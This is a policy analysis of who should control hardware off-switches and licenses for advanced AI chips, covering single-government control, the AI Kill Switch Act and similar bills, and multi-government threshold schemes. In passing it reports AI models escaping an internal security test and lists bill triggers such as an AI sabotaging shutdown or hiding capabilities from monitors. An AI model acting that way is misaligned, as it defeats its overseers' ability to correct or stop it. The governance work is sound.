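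A company that held the off-switch could also be infiltrated or pressured. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large NVIDIA customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned on November 12. Eleven days later the board reinstated him, after President Trump had lobbied it directly, according to Lau and colleagues. Whether or not the officials were right about her, a company that could start and stop much of the world's AI computing would attract foreign intelligence services. And a president who lobbies a board over its chief executive could also lobby it over a license, without issuing a formal order that a court or Congress might examine.

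It would be safer for BIS to sign the licenses and for NVIDIA only to deliver them. The government would have to run a signing service, but NVIDIA would lose most of its discretion. It could still replace the firmware in designs that rely on firmware.

### What one holder can do that several cannot

Under any threshold rule, only a sole holder can both stop the chips and start them again on its own authority. The number of holders needed to keep the chips running and the number needed to stop them add up to one more than the total number of holders. With one holder, both numbers are 1. With two or more, they add up to at least 3, so at least one of the two powers requires more than one party.

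The usual argument for control by one government is speed, but it applies much more to starting chips than to stopping them, because a refusal to renew licenses takes effect only as existing ones run out. Foster has suggested renewing licenses every six months. If renewal dates were spread evenly through the year, a government that stopped signing today would have halted about a sixth of the chips after a month. If licenses lasted a week, as in Petrie's example, the last chip would stop on day seven, or on day nine if several governments first needed two days to agree. Under some threshold rules, they might not need those two days, because a small group could block renewal without waiting for the others.

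Emergencies at AI companies can move faster than any of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that when OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alarm about one of its AI agents, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can do this because it runs the servers. A government with a license key couldn't stop the chips that quickly unless the licenses lasted only minutes, and then a brief fault in the signing service would stop them too.

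Restarting has no such delay, since a chip can run again as soon as it receives a new license. If BIS cut off a hospital's computing provider by mistake, it could sign new licenses the same day. A group of governments would first have to collect enough signatures, possibly including some from governments that had just refused to sign. A single holder's speed is therefore most useful after a wrongful stop, provided that the holder admits the mistake.

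A sole holder can also act on evidence it wants to keep secret. Much of what a government knows about smuggling or a secret training project may come from informants or intercepted messages, and persuading other key holders could expose those sources. Foster recalls a time when an American president's word was enough for allies and thinks that time has passed. Supporters of shared control see that as a reason to make Washington produce its evidence. But the loss of trust also means that some justified stops would come late or never under a shared scheme, because the government that knew the facts couldn't reveal them.

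Bargaining is also easier with one key holder. Washington could promise a country that its chips would keep running as long as the country allowed inspections, and no one else could break or veto that promise. If a group controlled the switch, each member could promise only how it would use its own signature.

The remaining advantage is clear responsibility. When chips stop under a shared dead man's switch, one key holder may have refused to sign, another may have lost its key and a third may not have answered, so each can blame the others. If only BIS signs, BIS is responsible. This clarity mainly helps people who can challenge the decision, however. American companies can complain to Congress, but a data center owner in Brazil would have much less chance of changing the outcome.

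### A supply chain that Washington can influence now

A government can demand an off-switch only if it has some power over the companies that make the chips, and the United States has a great deal. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate the industry, including NVIDIA in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in manufacturing equipment, and that these companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. The switch would also be needed on only a small share of chips, since high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

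BIS used this power in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips now need a US license to go to any data center in the world that supplies more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Chip factories anywhere in the world also need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has an approved or authorized status. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so the rule immediately disrupted business for those that did not already have approval.

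That is quick and far-reaching, and no other government had to vote for it. It also shows how a single decision-maker can hurt friendly companies at short notice. Another bill in the defense package, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment. Eastland says that under this bill American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then impose the controls beyond US borders.

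But these facts are better evidence that Washington could get off-switches built than that it should hold the keys. CNAS thought that a small group of supplier countries would need to coordinate to put the mechanism into all advanced chips, and named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners. Foster concludes from the same supply chain that the six or eight countries with leverage over it should share responsibility. If building the switch requires these countries' cooperation, they have some basis for demanding a key.

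A supporter of control by one government could argue that Washington should start alone and share control later, because manufacturers would make more chips without a switch during each year of negotiation. CNAS noted that governments would not have to use the mechanisms as soon as they were installed, so there would be time to settle the rules.

If the United States controlled the switch alone at first and shared control later, its new partners would find the handover hard to trust because they could not rule out that it had kept a complete copy of the key. Replacing the key would solve this problem, but chips with the public key fixed in their wiring cannot accept a new one. Starting alone and sharing later is therefore realistic only if the first generation of chips is built to accept new public keys, under rules that the future partners have inspected.

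### One point of theft, coercion and leverage

A sole holder is a single point of failure. A single theft of its signing key would let the thief license any chip, and if its signing service had a long outage, nobody else could keep the chips running. Anyone who could bribe, blackmail or command the officials in charge would control every customer's computing.

Theft is the easiest of these dangers to tolerate, because a thief with a copy of the key could only keep chips running that should stop. Nobody can stop chips remotely today, so theft would leave governments roughly where they are now, though the loss would be serious if they had relaxed export bans because they were relying on the switch. Keeping backups and requiring several officers to act together would reduce the risk further but, as with the Clipper chip, would not protect a foreign customer against the government itself.

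O'Gara and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to hardware controls, warn about this concentration of control. Regulators with too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them could obstruct legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. Washington could also use the switch to pressure other countries, threatening to disable their chips in a dispute over tariffs or military bases, whatever the switch was originally for.

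Defenders reply that the United States already has this leverage. BIS can deny a country new chips, and the November rule shows how far its authority extends. They argue that an operating license only makes this power more precise, and might even lead to milder use of it, because a government that can cut off one smuggler has less need to restrict a whole country.

The reply is right about future sales but not about chips a customer already has. Imagine a country with 300,000 advanced chips that buys another 100,000 each year. If Washington stops exports, after a year the country has 300,000 chips instead of 400,000, a quarter fewer, and has had a year to look for other suppliers. If Washington stops renewing operating licenses, all the country's chips stop working within one license period. Stockpiling chips in advance wouldn't help, because those would stop working too.

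A switch controlled by the United States would therefore be a much stronger weapon against the country in this example than an export ban. Its strength would depend partly on how long each license lasts. Six-month licenses would give a threatened country time to negotiate, while week-long licenses, which are better for emergencies, would give it almost none.

Foster, who has done more than most members of Congress to promote licensing, does not want one government to hold the key. In the talk, Foster said the rest of the free world would not accept President Trump deciding alone who may keep operating their chips. Foster would not rely on any other single government either, since one may become untrustworthy and another, such as Taiwan's, might not survive a war. Foster suggested giving six countries a key each and letting any four of them issue a license.

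## Dividing the authority inside one country

Foster wants to limit each government's power over the chips by giving keys to other governments. A government could also try to limit its own power by dividing the authority to stop computing among a company, a regulator, a court and a legislature. No country has done this for AI chips. The US bills that come closest, and similar proposals in California and the United Kingdom, concern AI models and the online services that provide them, not switches inside chips. They are still the nearest legal evidence, because their drafters also had to decide who may order a stop, on what grounds, for how long and with what right of appeal.

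### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, The Next Web reported, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal security test. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. That company would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down completely.

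The secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Since all of them work for the president, consultation might catch a mistake but would give little protection against a president who wanted the stop. The Next Web makes a similar objection, that the sitting administration would decide when to use the switch.

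Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
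- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Next Web calls this bar high, at least on paper, and it is for deaths and damage, but the loss-of-control scenario has no minimum harm. An AI agent that wiped one customer's database while pursuing an unintended goal could qualify. The secretary's response would still have to be proportionate, which could mean slowing the model or disabling one capability.

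In other respects the power is narrower than its sponsors suggest. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened. The revenue test, read literally, might also exclude a model that a company has not yet released, because it earned nothing last year. Yet the models that prompted the legislation included an unreleased one. The secretary could fix this, since the bill allows the definitions to be changed by regulation every year.

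An order under the bill has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The secretary, who gave the order, then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the judges and does not suspend the order while they deliberate, so the company would have to request a suspension. Customers have no right to petition, even if their business depends on the model. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill gives Congress no special power to end one.

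The bill's strongest division of power is between giving the order and carrying it out. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, so a company could refuse. After notice and a hearing, refusing could cost it up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That would ruin a company that only just met the revenue threshold, but one of the largest AI companies could hold out for a while if it was convinced that the order was unlawful. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) treats this reliance on private companies as a weakness, which it is when the order is justified, but it also makes the power harder for a government to misuse.

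### Who decides under the other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and make the developer, not the federal government, responsible for using it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A stop would depend on the company's judgment and require no official finding. This would keep the switch out of a president's hands, but the public would have to rely on a company to shut down its own product, possibly at enormous cost to itself. A customer who thought the shutdown unjustified might have little recourse. Anthropic's standard terms for its Claude models, for instance, exclude liability for losses that a suspension of service causes.

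On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24, according to Targeted News Service. The Kennedy and Kean bills have not become law, and neither has the AI Kill Switch Act. It could be months before President Trump signs any such bill, according to ITPro's October article *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Any of these bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse.

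Other proposals would let officials act before anything has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would allow the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California issued an order on AI on September 18 and published recommendations on November 18 that include the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lawmakers have not yet acted on the recommendations, but the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the state legislature from January.

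Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has specified what evidence would prove an "emergency". A vague trigger lets officials act on dangers the drafters did not foresee, but it gives a judge little to test their decision against. Two recently signed California bills, which create independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, may offer a partial remedy. If a shutdown required a finding by one of these organizations, the official who gave the order would no longer decide the facts alone. California's recommendations call for independent testing and shutdown authority but, in Bureau of AI's summary, do not make one a condition of the other.

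A member of the UK Parliament has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order an AI shutdown. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. This proposal is the closest to a chip off-switch, because the order could apply to a whole data center running the AI as well as to the AI itself. It was still one member's proposal in July 2026, when a legal article on Mondaq described it.

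### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government stopped an AI service in June 2026 without any of these laws. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because it feared attackers could use Mythos to find and exploit security flaws in computer systems. Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

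One department shut down a major service for 19 days, using a law meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. The shutdown cut off British customers without warning, as well as American customers whom the order was never supposed to affect.

Lieu complained that Commerce had invoked the export law awkwardly and wants the government to have a clear procedure for shutting down rogue models, as reported in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But the AI Kill Switch Act could hardly have replaced the June order. Commerce acted on a fear of what people might do with Mythos, and the bill requires an incident that has already occurred. Nor would the bill take away any of Commerce's export powers. An administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one, where companies have fewer rights. (The main US export-control statute,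 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.)

The same could happen with chips. Congress might require a judge's approval before BIS could refuse an operating license, but BIS could easily avoid the judge if declaring the owner in breach of an export condition had the same result. A law that divides the power to stop chips therefore has to close the other legal routes to stopping them.

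The June dates also show that a slow appeal does little good. Under the timetable in the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic would have had until June 14 to ask for reconsideration and might have waited until June 19 for an answer. The deadline for going to court would have been August 11, six weeks after the real order ended. Anthropic could have filed on the first day, but unless the judges were willing to suspend the order within days, it would have ended before they ruled.

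### When nobody has the authority to stop

Checks on a switch also make it easier for a dangerous system to keep running while people argue about who may act. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez studied how AI systems are stopped in practice, using roughly 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Perez recorded what stopped each system and what could have stopped it. Where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one, Perez also recorded whether the missing element was technological or legal.

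Perez had specified four hypotheses in advance, and the record supported the first three. The first was that no stop would occur in a large majority of incidents. The second was that this would more often be because nobody had the technology or legal authority to stop the system than because somebody failed to act or a stop was impossible even in principle. The third was that when somebody could have provided a way to stop the system but had not, the gap would more often be in law or institutions than in technology. The fourth was that incidents with autonomous agents would be rare, and physically catastrophic ones especially rare, but the record supported only the rarity of agentic incidents.

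The first result is probably inflated, because if an operator stops a system before it hurts anyone, there may be no harm to report, and the successful stop never enters the database. The other results depend on one researcher's judgment of what could have stopped a system that nobody stopped. The database also collects harms that AI systems cause, not harms from shutting them down, so it cannot show how often officials would abuse a switch.

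Even so, the finding about missing legal authority suggests that a perfect off-switch in every chip could leave the more common problem unsolved, because nobody would have the right to use it. There is also a technical problem. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals reported that their organizations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had forecast.

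### What each check costs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends procedural safeguards for any government control over computing, such as public comment on proposed rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general, advisory boards, public reports and review by the courts. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress, but it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from disclosure. It adds no protection for an official or engineer who reveals that the grounds for an order were false.

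Several of these safeguards are too slow for an emergency. Public comment can help define the grounds for a stop in advance, but it can take months, so it can't be used to examine a particular stop as it happens. The main checks on an individual order are prior court approval, later review, automatic expiry, and renewal by the legislature.

| Check | Delay before chips can stop | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it misses |
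|---|---|---|---|
| Court approval beforehand | Hours to days | Stops for which officials have no evidence | Stops based on secret evidence that the owner cannot challenge |
| Court review afterwards | None | Long wrongful stops | Short stops, and losses before the ruling |
| Automatic expiry | None | Stops that continue because nobody ends them | Repeated renewals |
| Renewal by the legislature | None at first | Long stops without political support | Stops aimed at unpopular or foreign owners |

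Prior approval is the only one of these that can prevent a wrongful stop altogether. The delay is a serious drawback for an online service, which the operator can cut off in minutes. It matters less for chip licenses, because that switch is already slow. Waiting two days for a judge adds little when a license lasts six months, and the government has less reason to act without a judge as licenses get longer.

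Reviewing a shutdown order after it takes effect lets the government act quickly, but the owner bears the harm from any error until the ruling. This works better if the reviewer is not the official who gave the order, and if the reviewer's failure to respond counts in the owner's favor. The reconsideration stage in the AI Kill Switch Act meets neither condition, though a court can still intervene.

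With automatic expiry, a stop ends without anybody having to win a case against it. Under a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to renew its June order on June 19 and again on June 26, and each time somebody would have had to sign a statement that the danger persisted. A justified stop could lapse because officials miss a deadline, but a more common problem may be that renewal becomes a formality. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran going since 1979. Expiry is therefore a much stronger check if somebody other than the original decision-maker has to approve the renewal.

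A legislature is the most independent candidate for that job but also the slowest. In 2026 the House of Representatives had only the week of September 14 to act before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections. If officials had ordered a stop on September 21 under a law requiring a vote within 30 days, the stop would have lapsed on October 21 with the House away, unless its leaders had called members back. A vote makes more sense for a stop meant to last months, because the decision then depends less on what happened in one data center than on whether the country wants to do without the computing.

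The best compromise is probably to let the regulator stop chips at once but make the order lapse within days unless a court approves it. Similarly, US intelligence law lets the attorney general authorize emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. With the same deadline for chips, an abusive regulator could still cause a week of disruption, which is a lot for a hospital but perhaps tolerable for a company training its next model.

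### Giving a court a key

These checks all depend on someone ordering a stop. Under a dead man's switch, chips stop when nobody renews their licenses, so a regulator could let the licenses lapse while claiming that it was still considering the renewal. The owner would then have no decision to appeal. A chip law would therefore have to treat a failure to renew by a certain date as a stop order, with the same limits and rights of appeal.

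When an order against an online service expires, the company can turn the service back on, but licensed chips stay off after an order against them ends until somebody provides a valid signature. A court could command the regulator to sign, but the ruling alone would not turn the chips back on.

One solution is to give the court its own key, but whether this restrains the regulator depends on the signing rule. If each license needs signatures from both the regulator and the court, either can stop the chips by refusing, so the court gains that power without limiting the regulator's. If either signature is enough, the chips stop only when both refuse. The regulator then in effect needs the court's prior approval to stop the chips, and the court can restart them if the regulator won't. However, a thief would need only one of the two keys to issue licenses. A judge couldn't sign thousands of licenses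 a second, so in practice a court officer would run a standby signing service and use it only after a ruling.

A chip switch would remove a company's power to refuse a shutdown, which acts as a check on the government. An AI developer that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could refuse and risk the fines while it waited for a judge, but a data center owner whose chip licenses had run out could not keep computing. The switch would also greatly extend the government's reach. Ted Lieu has acknowledged, according to his office, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A chip switch would stop those models too, on any chip that needed a license. Without the company's power to refuse, the court and the regulator's own staff would have to do more to restrain the use of the switch.

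A legislature could help most by setting license terms in advance. If the law required licenses to last at least three months and the regulator to decide on each renewal a month before expiry, every owner would have at least a month to get a hearing before any chips stopped. Owners whose chips ought to stop would also get that month, so the rule suits disputes over export conditions much better than emergencies.

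Foreign owners would benefit least from dividing the authority inside one country. Even if they had a right to appear in an American court, they would be asking American judges to overrule their own government's refusal of a license, often on a question of national security. When British customers lost access to Mythos and Fable in June, no British authority could restore it. A British court also couldn't keep American-licensed chips in London running unless somebody in Britain held a key that could do so.

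## The case for control shared among governments

Proposals for shared control differ in what governments would sign and how many must sign. For example, a British key would protect customers in Britain only if Britain's signature alone were enough to keep their chips running. If every license also needed an American signature, the United States could still stop those chips by refusing to sign.

### A shared start switch

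One approach is to share control over the start of large training runs and leave the chips' everyday operation alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests dividing a "start switch" among several parties, or giving it to a third party. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes on the use of large amounts of computing power. In the version the paper describes most fully, the chips begin a job only if all the parties have signed it. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the signing rights. The paper cites the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but it calls the idea speculative and says that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

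A start switch requires far fewer decisions than an operating license, so officials could read the application for each of the world's largest training runs. A refusal also does less damage, because it blocks only one planned run and all other computing continues. But if a government approves a run in March and discovers in April that it is dangerous, it can't use the switch to stop the run, unless the approval covered only a few weeks of computing.

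In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that could include a start switch for AI chips. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members restrict exports of nuclear material to states that have not accepted international safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards of a new international agency. They would begin with a chip registry and random audits, and later require security features in every advanced chip. The start switch might be one of these features and would need the approval of all parties, an arrangement Belfield compares to distributing a veto.

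Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are based there. Belfield thinks the agency would be more likely to consist of US allies than to include China. If those five countries held vetoes, each could block a reckless project in any of the others, but a customer in China or the United Arab Emirates would have to satisfy five foreign governments instead of one.

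*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes control by officials instead of keys. A coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor every training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be illegal. (The upper limit is about a twentieth of the estimated computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.) Official approval is easier to set up than a cryptographic switch, but a developer can ignore it and risk punishment later, whereas a working start switch would prevent an unapproved run from starting.

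Sastry and colleagues think the veto makes it harder for one company or country to endanger everyone else by acting alone. But it also gives each veto holder enormous power over technical progress, and they note that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked desirable projects, including some that would have served the vetoes' own purpose.

The voters would also need information that a developer may not want foreign officials to see. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might confirm that a run stays within an agreed size while keeping its design secret. Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research.

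### Why rival governments might agree

Allies already have some reason to trust one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rivals could share control as well. It is the third part of the FlexHEG proposal for tamper-proof processors.

The case for shared control starts from the fear that a country with a lead in AI could use its AI to make further progress, until nobody could catch up. The leading country might eventually neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons. A country that was militarily strong but falling behind in AI might then be tempted to attack while it still could.

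The leading country could offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a verifiable promise that its AI will not threaten other states' security. It might promise, for example, not to develop technology that undermines their nuclear deterrents. This would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead. But its rivals would have to watch for technologies that nobody has thought of yet, and by the time one appeared they might be too weak to object.

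Lagging countries may therefore prefer to press early for a balance of power guarantee, which limits how far anyone can get ahead. One version is a mutual veto, under which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licenses. The veto is meant to give lagging countries something to bargain with when they ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. They liken it to a milder form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

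The best argument for shared control may be that it lasts. A new government can quickly withdraw from an ordinary treaty, but if the chips accept new rules only with several states' signatures, no member can change the rules alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by producing unrestricted ones, but building up a stock would take time, during which the others could react. Shared keys therefore give foreign buyers some protection against a government that becomes untrustworthy after the chips are sold, which no court or regulator in Washington can offer them.

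### Five blocs with one key each

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) each hold one key. Each also has a million AI chips. Every chip needs its own license, so a key holder can sign licenses for some chips and not others.

If each license needs all five signatures, any one bloc can stop every chip. If India refused to sign any licenses during a trade dispute, all five million chips, including India's own, would stop when their licenses ran out. India could instead sign only for Indian chips, but the other four blocs would probably retaliate by refusing to sign for India. This mutual dependence discourages abuse, but one stubborn or reckless government could still cause a worldwide shutdown.

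Under a 3-of-5 rule, no bloc has a veto. If India refuses to sign, or both India and ASEAN refuse, the other three can still issue the license. But any three blocs can halt the chips in the other two. If the United States, the European Union and India stop signing for chips in China and ASEAN, the two million chips there can get only two signatures and will stop. The other three million keep running because their governments can sign for one another. Ten different groups of three could do this, and each bloc is outside four of them.

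China and ASEAN couldn't retaliate, because nobody would need their signatures. To cut off the others without facing retaliation, a coalition must be large enough both to block their licenses and to issue its own. Three blocs can do this under a 3-of-5 rule, but a 4-of-5 or 2-of-5 rule requires four, and under unanimity no coalition can do it. A bare majority rule therefore makes it easiest to cut off a minority, even though it sounds like a fair compromise.

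To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip run with a license from any one of the major states. China could then license every Chinese chip, and nobody's chips would stop unless all five blocs refused to license them. This largely answers Castro's objection that foreign customers would have to fear a unilateral American shutdown. The switch would still work against smugglers and terrorist groups, as long as no key holder sponsored them. But it could not restrain a key holder's own project, and that restraint is the purpose of the mutual veto.

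A one-signature rule also wouldn't solve what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. A government could tell its treaty partners that a shipment of chips had been lost at sea, move the chips to a secret data center and license them itself. Its partners would want proof that nobody had licensed those chips. According to Petrie and colleagues, proving that a license hasn't been issued is technically harder than proving that one has, which a government can easily do by showing the license.

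### Who may change the rules

FlexHEG devices could also enforce a ruleset, a program that determines which computations a chip may run. For example, it might block training runs above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. All devices would normally have the same ruleset, so the people who write it could not easily single out one company. They would change it through firmware updates, which the devices would accept only with the right signatures.

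In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small group of "approvers" must sign each update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and a group of smaller states could share one seat. Requiring every signature prevents some countries from imposing rules that serve their own political aims, but it may also block a necessary rule. New restrictions can be no stricter than the least strict approver will accept. If four blocs want to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations and India insists on 10²⁷, the limit will be 10²⁷ or there will be no limit. Each additional approver also slows the negotiations, while AI keeps advancing.

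The main alternative is a supermajority. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four blocs could adopt the stricter limit over India's objection. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might negotiate a vote of its own.

A supermajority requirement stops a single government from blocking a needed rule, but it also lets the others pass one that hurts a particular country. They might slow down a type of chip or AI model that is popular mainly in that country, for example to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block new rules by itself. (When a rule needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not the n − k they give.) If every major state gets that many, new rules will need the agreement of all of them. These states might accept fewer votes if none of them could tell which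 would be outvoted.

### Rules that expire

Agreeing on a rule achieves little if chip owners don't install it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each update a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, tracked by a clock in the device. The device would lock if its owner hadn't installed a new update by then. This would prevent owners from keeping outdated, more permissive rules. It would also make it harder for a state to delay installing a new restriction and exploit its advantage over rivals that had already installed it.

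When approvers disagree, rules that never expire favor whoever likes the current ones, because that approver can keep them in force by refusing to sign new ones. If the rules do expire, a refusal eventually locks every device, so the advantage passes to the approver who minds a shutdown least. That could be a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since its refusal could disable everyone else's computing while its own continued.

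To avoid this, the basic scheme lets a majority of the approvers extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. In the five-bloc example, any one bloc could then veto a new rule, but three would have to refuse an extension to lock the chips. Because keeping the rules takes fewer approvals than changing them, the scheme can make change difficult without making a shutdown easy. The drawback is that a bloc with good reasons for a shutdown would need two allies.

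But the number of signatures required for an extension can't be too low. If one were enough, a government could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers, whose chips couldn't detect that a newer ruleset existed. Other governments could demand that the chips report which version they are running, but the cheating government might again claim that some chips had gone missing. Alternatively, each approver could keep its key in a tamper-proof processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

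A high approval threshold brings back the threat of a shutdown, especially when there are few approvers. With three approvers and majority rule, any two could refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third. Some people might welcome this if the two demanded more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

Governments that worry mostly about future abuse could agree on a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The devices wouldn't need to force updates on their owners, who could install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would rule out oppressive new restrictions, but also compulsory security fixes and restrictions to address newly discovered dangers. It makes most sense if a serious incident has already persuaded governments to begin with very strict rules, which they can relax as they learn more.

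Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement that needs no common rulemaking body. Each government would irrevocably commit its own devices to certain rules for a fixed period, on condition that the others did the same. They could take turns committing a fraction of their chips at a time, and renew the commitments well before they expired, so that the others would have some warning if one failed to renew. No government would hold a key to another's chips. But any government could leave at the end of a period without permission, so the arrangement protects the others only for months or years.

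### Using the veto deliberately

Most of these arrangements are meant to keep one state from blocking all the others. Aarne and Petrie also consider the possibility that such a veto is desirable. If AI development could endanger all of humanity, perhaps it should require the consent of every major stakeholder. On this view, a deadlock would only delay the dangerous work until they agree. The veto would prevent one country from imposing a grave risk on the others, but it could also delay valuable research indefinitely, and a government might demand concessions on an unrelated matter before lifting it.

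A veto's leverage depends on whether others believe its holder would use it. If using the veto would also shut down hospitals and banks around the world, few would believe a threat to use it over one risky training run. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs or large expansions of existing AI services would be easier to use, and so more credible. Aarne and Petrie consider such a targeted veto difficult to implement. A simpler option might be to separate the chips used for AI research from those that run finished models, and apply the veto only to the research chips.

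### A fallback for chips without signatures

Similarly, a device could fall back to a baseline ruleset when its license or current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because it guarantees some computing that no key holder can take away.

Chips could do two kinds of work without a license. The first is any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world, on the theory that malicious actors could get that much computing power elsewhere. The second is work that the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation. If the authorities approved most popular models, many chips might never need a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new AI.

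To see how this changes the five-bloc example, suppose each bloc uses 80 percent of its chips for work the baseline permits and 20 percent for research it doesn't.

| Signatures needed | What happens | Chips that stop without a fallback | Chips that stop with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | India refuses to sign for anyone | 5 million | 1 million |
| Any three | The US, EU and India refuse to sign for China and ASEAN | 2 million | 400,000 |
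| Any one | The US, EU and India refuse to sign for China and ASEAN | None | None |

With unanimous licensing and a fallback, India can halt advanced AI research everywhere but can't cut off services people already use. This is close to the deliberate veto, and much easier to defend than a power to stop everything. Under the 3-of-5 rule, China and ASEAN keep their existing services but can't develop new models, while the other three blocs can. They avoid an immediate crisis but fall further behind. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced research, even with a fallback.

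The fallback also has problems. It has to be beyond the key holders' reach, so they could not reliably force owners to install corrections. A loophole might therefore stay open for the life of the chip, and a model that they approved permanently and later found to be dangerous might stay usable for just as long. If each state could grant permanent approvals on its own, it could exempt its own projects from the shared rules.

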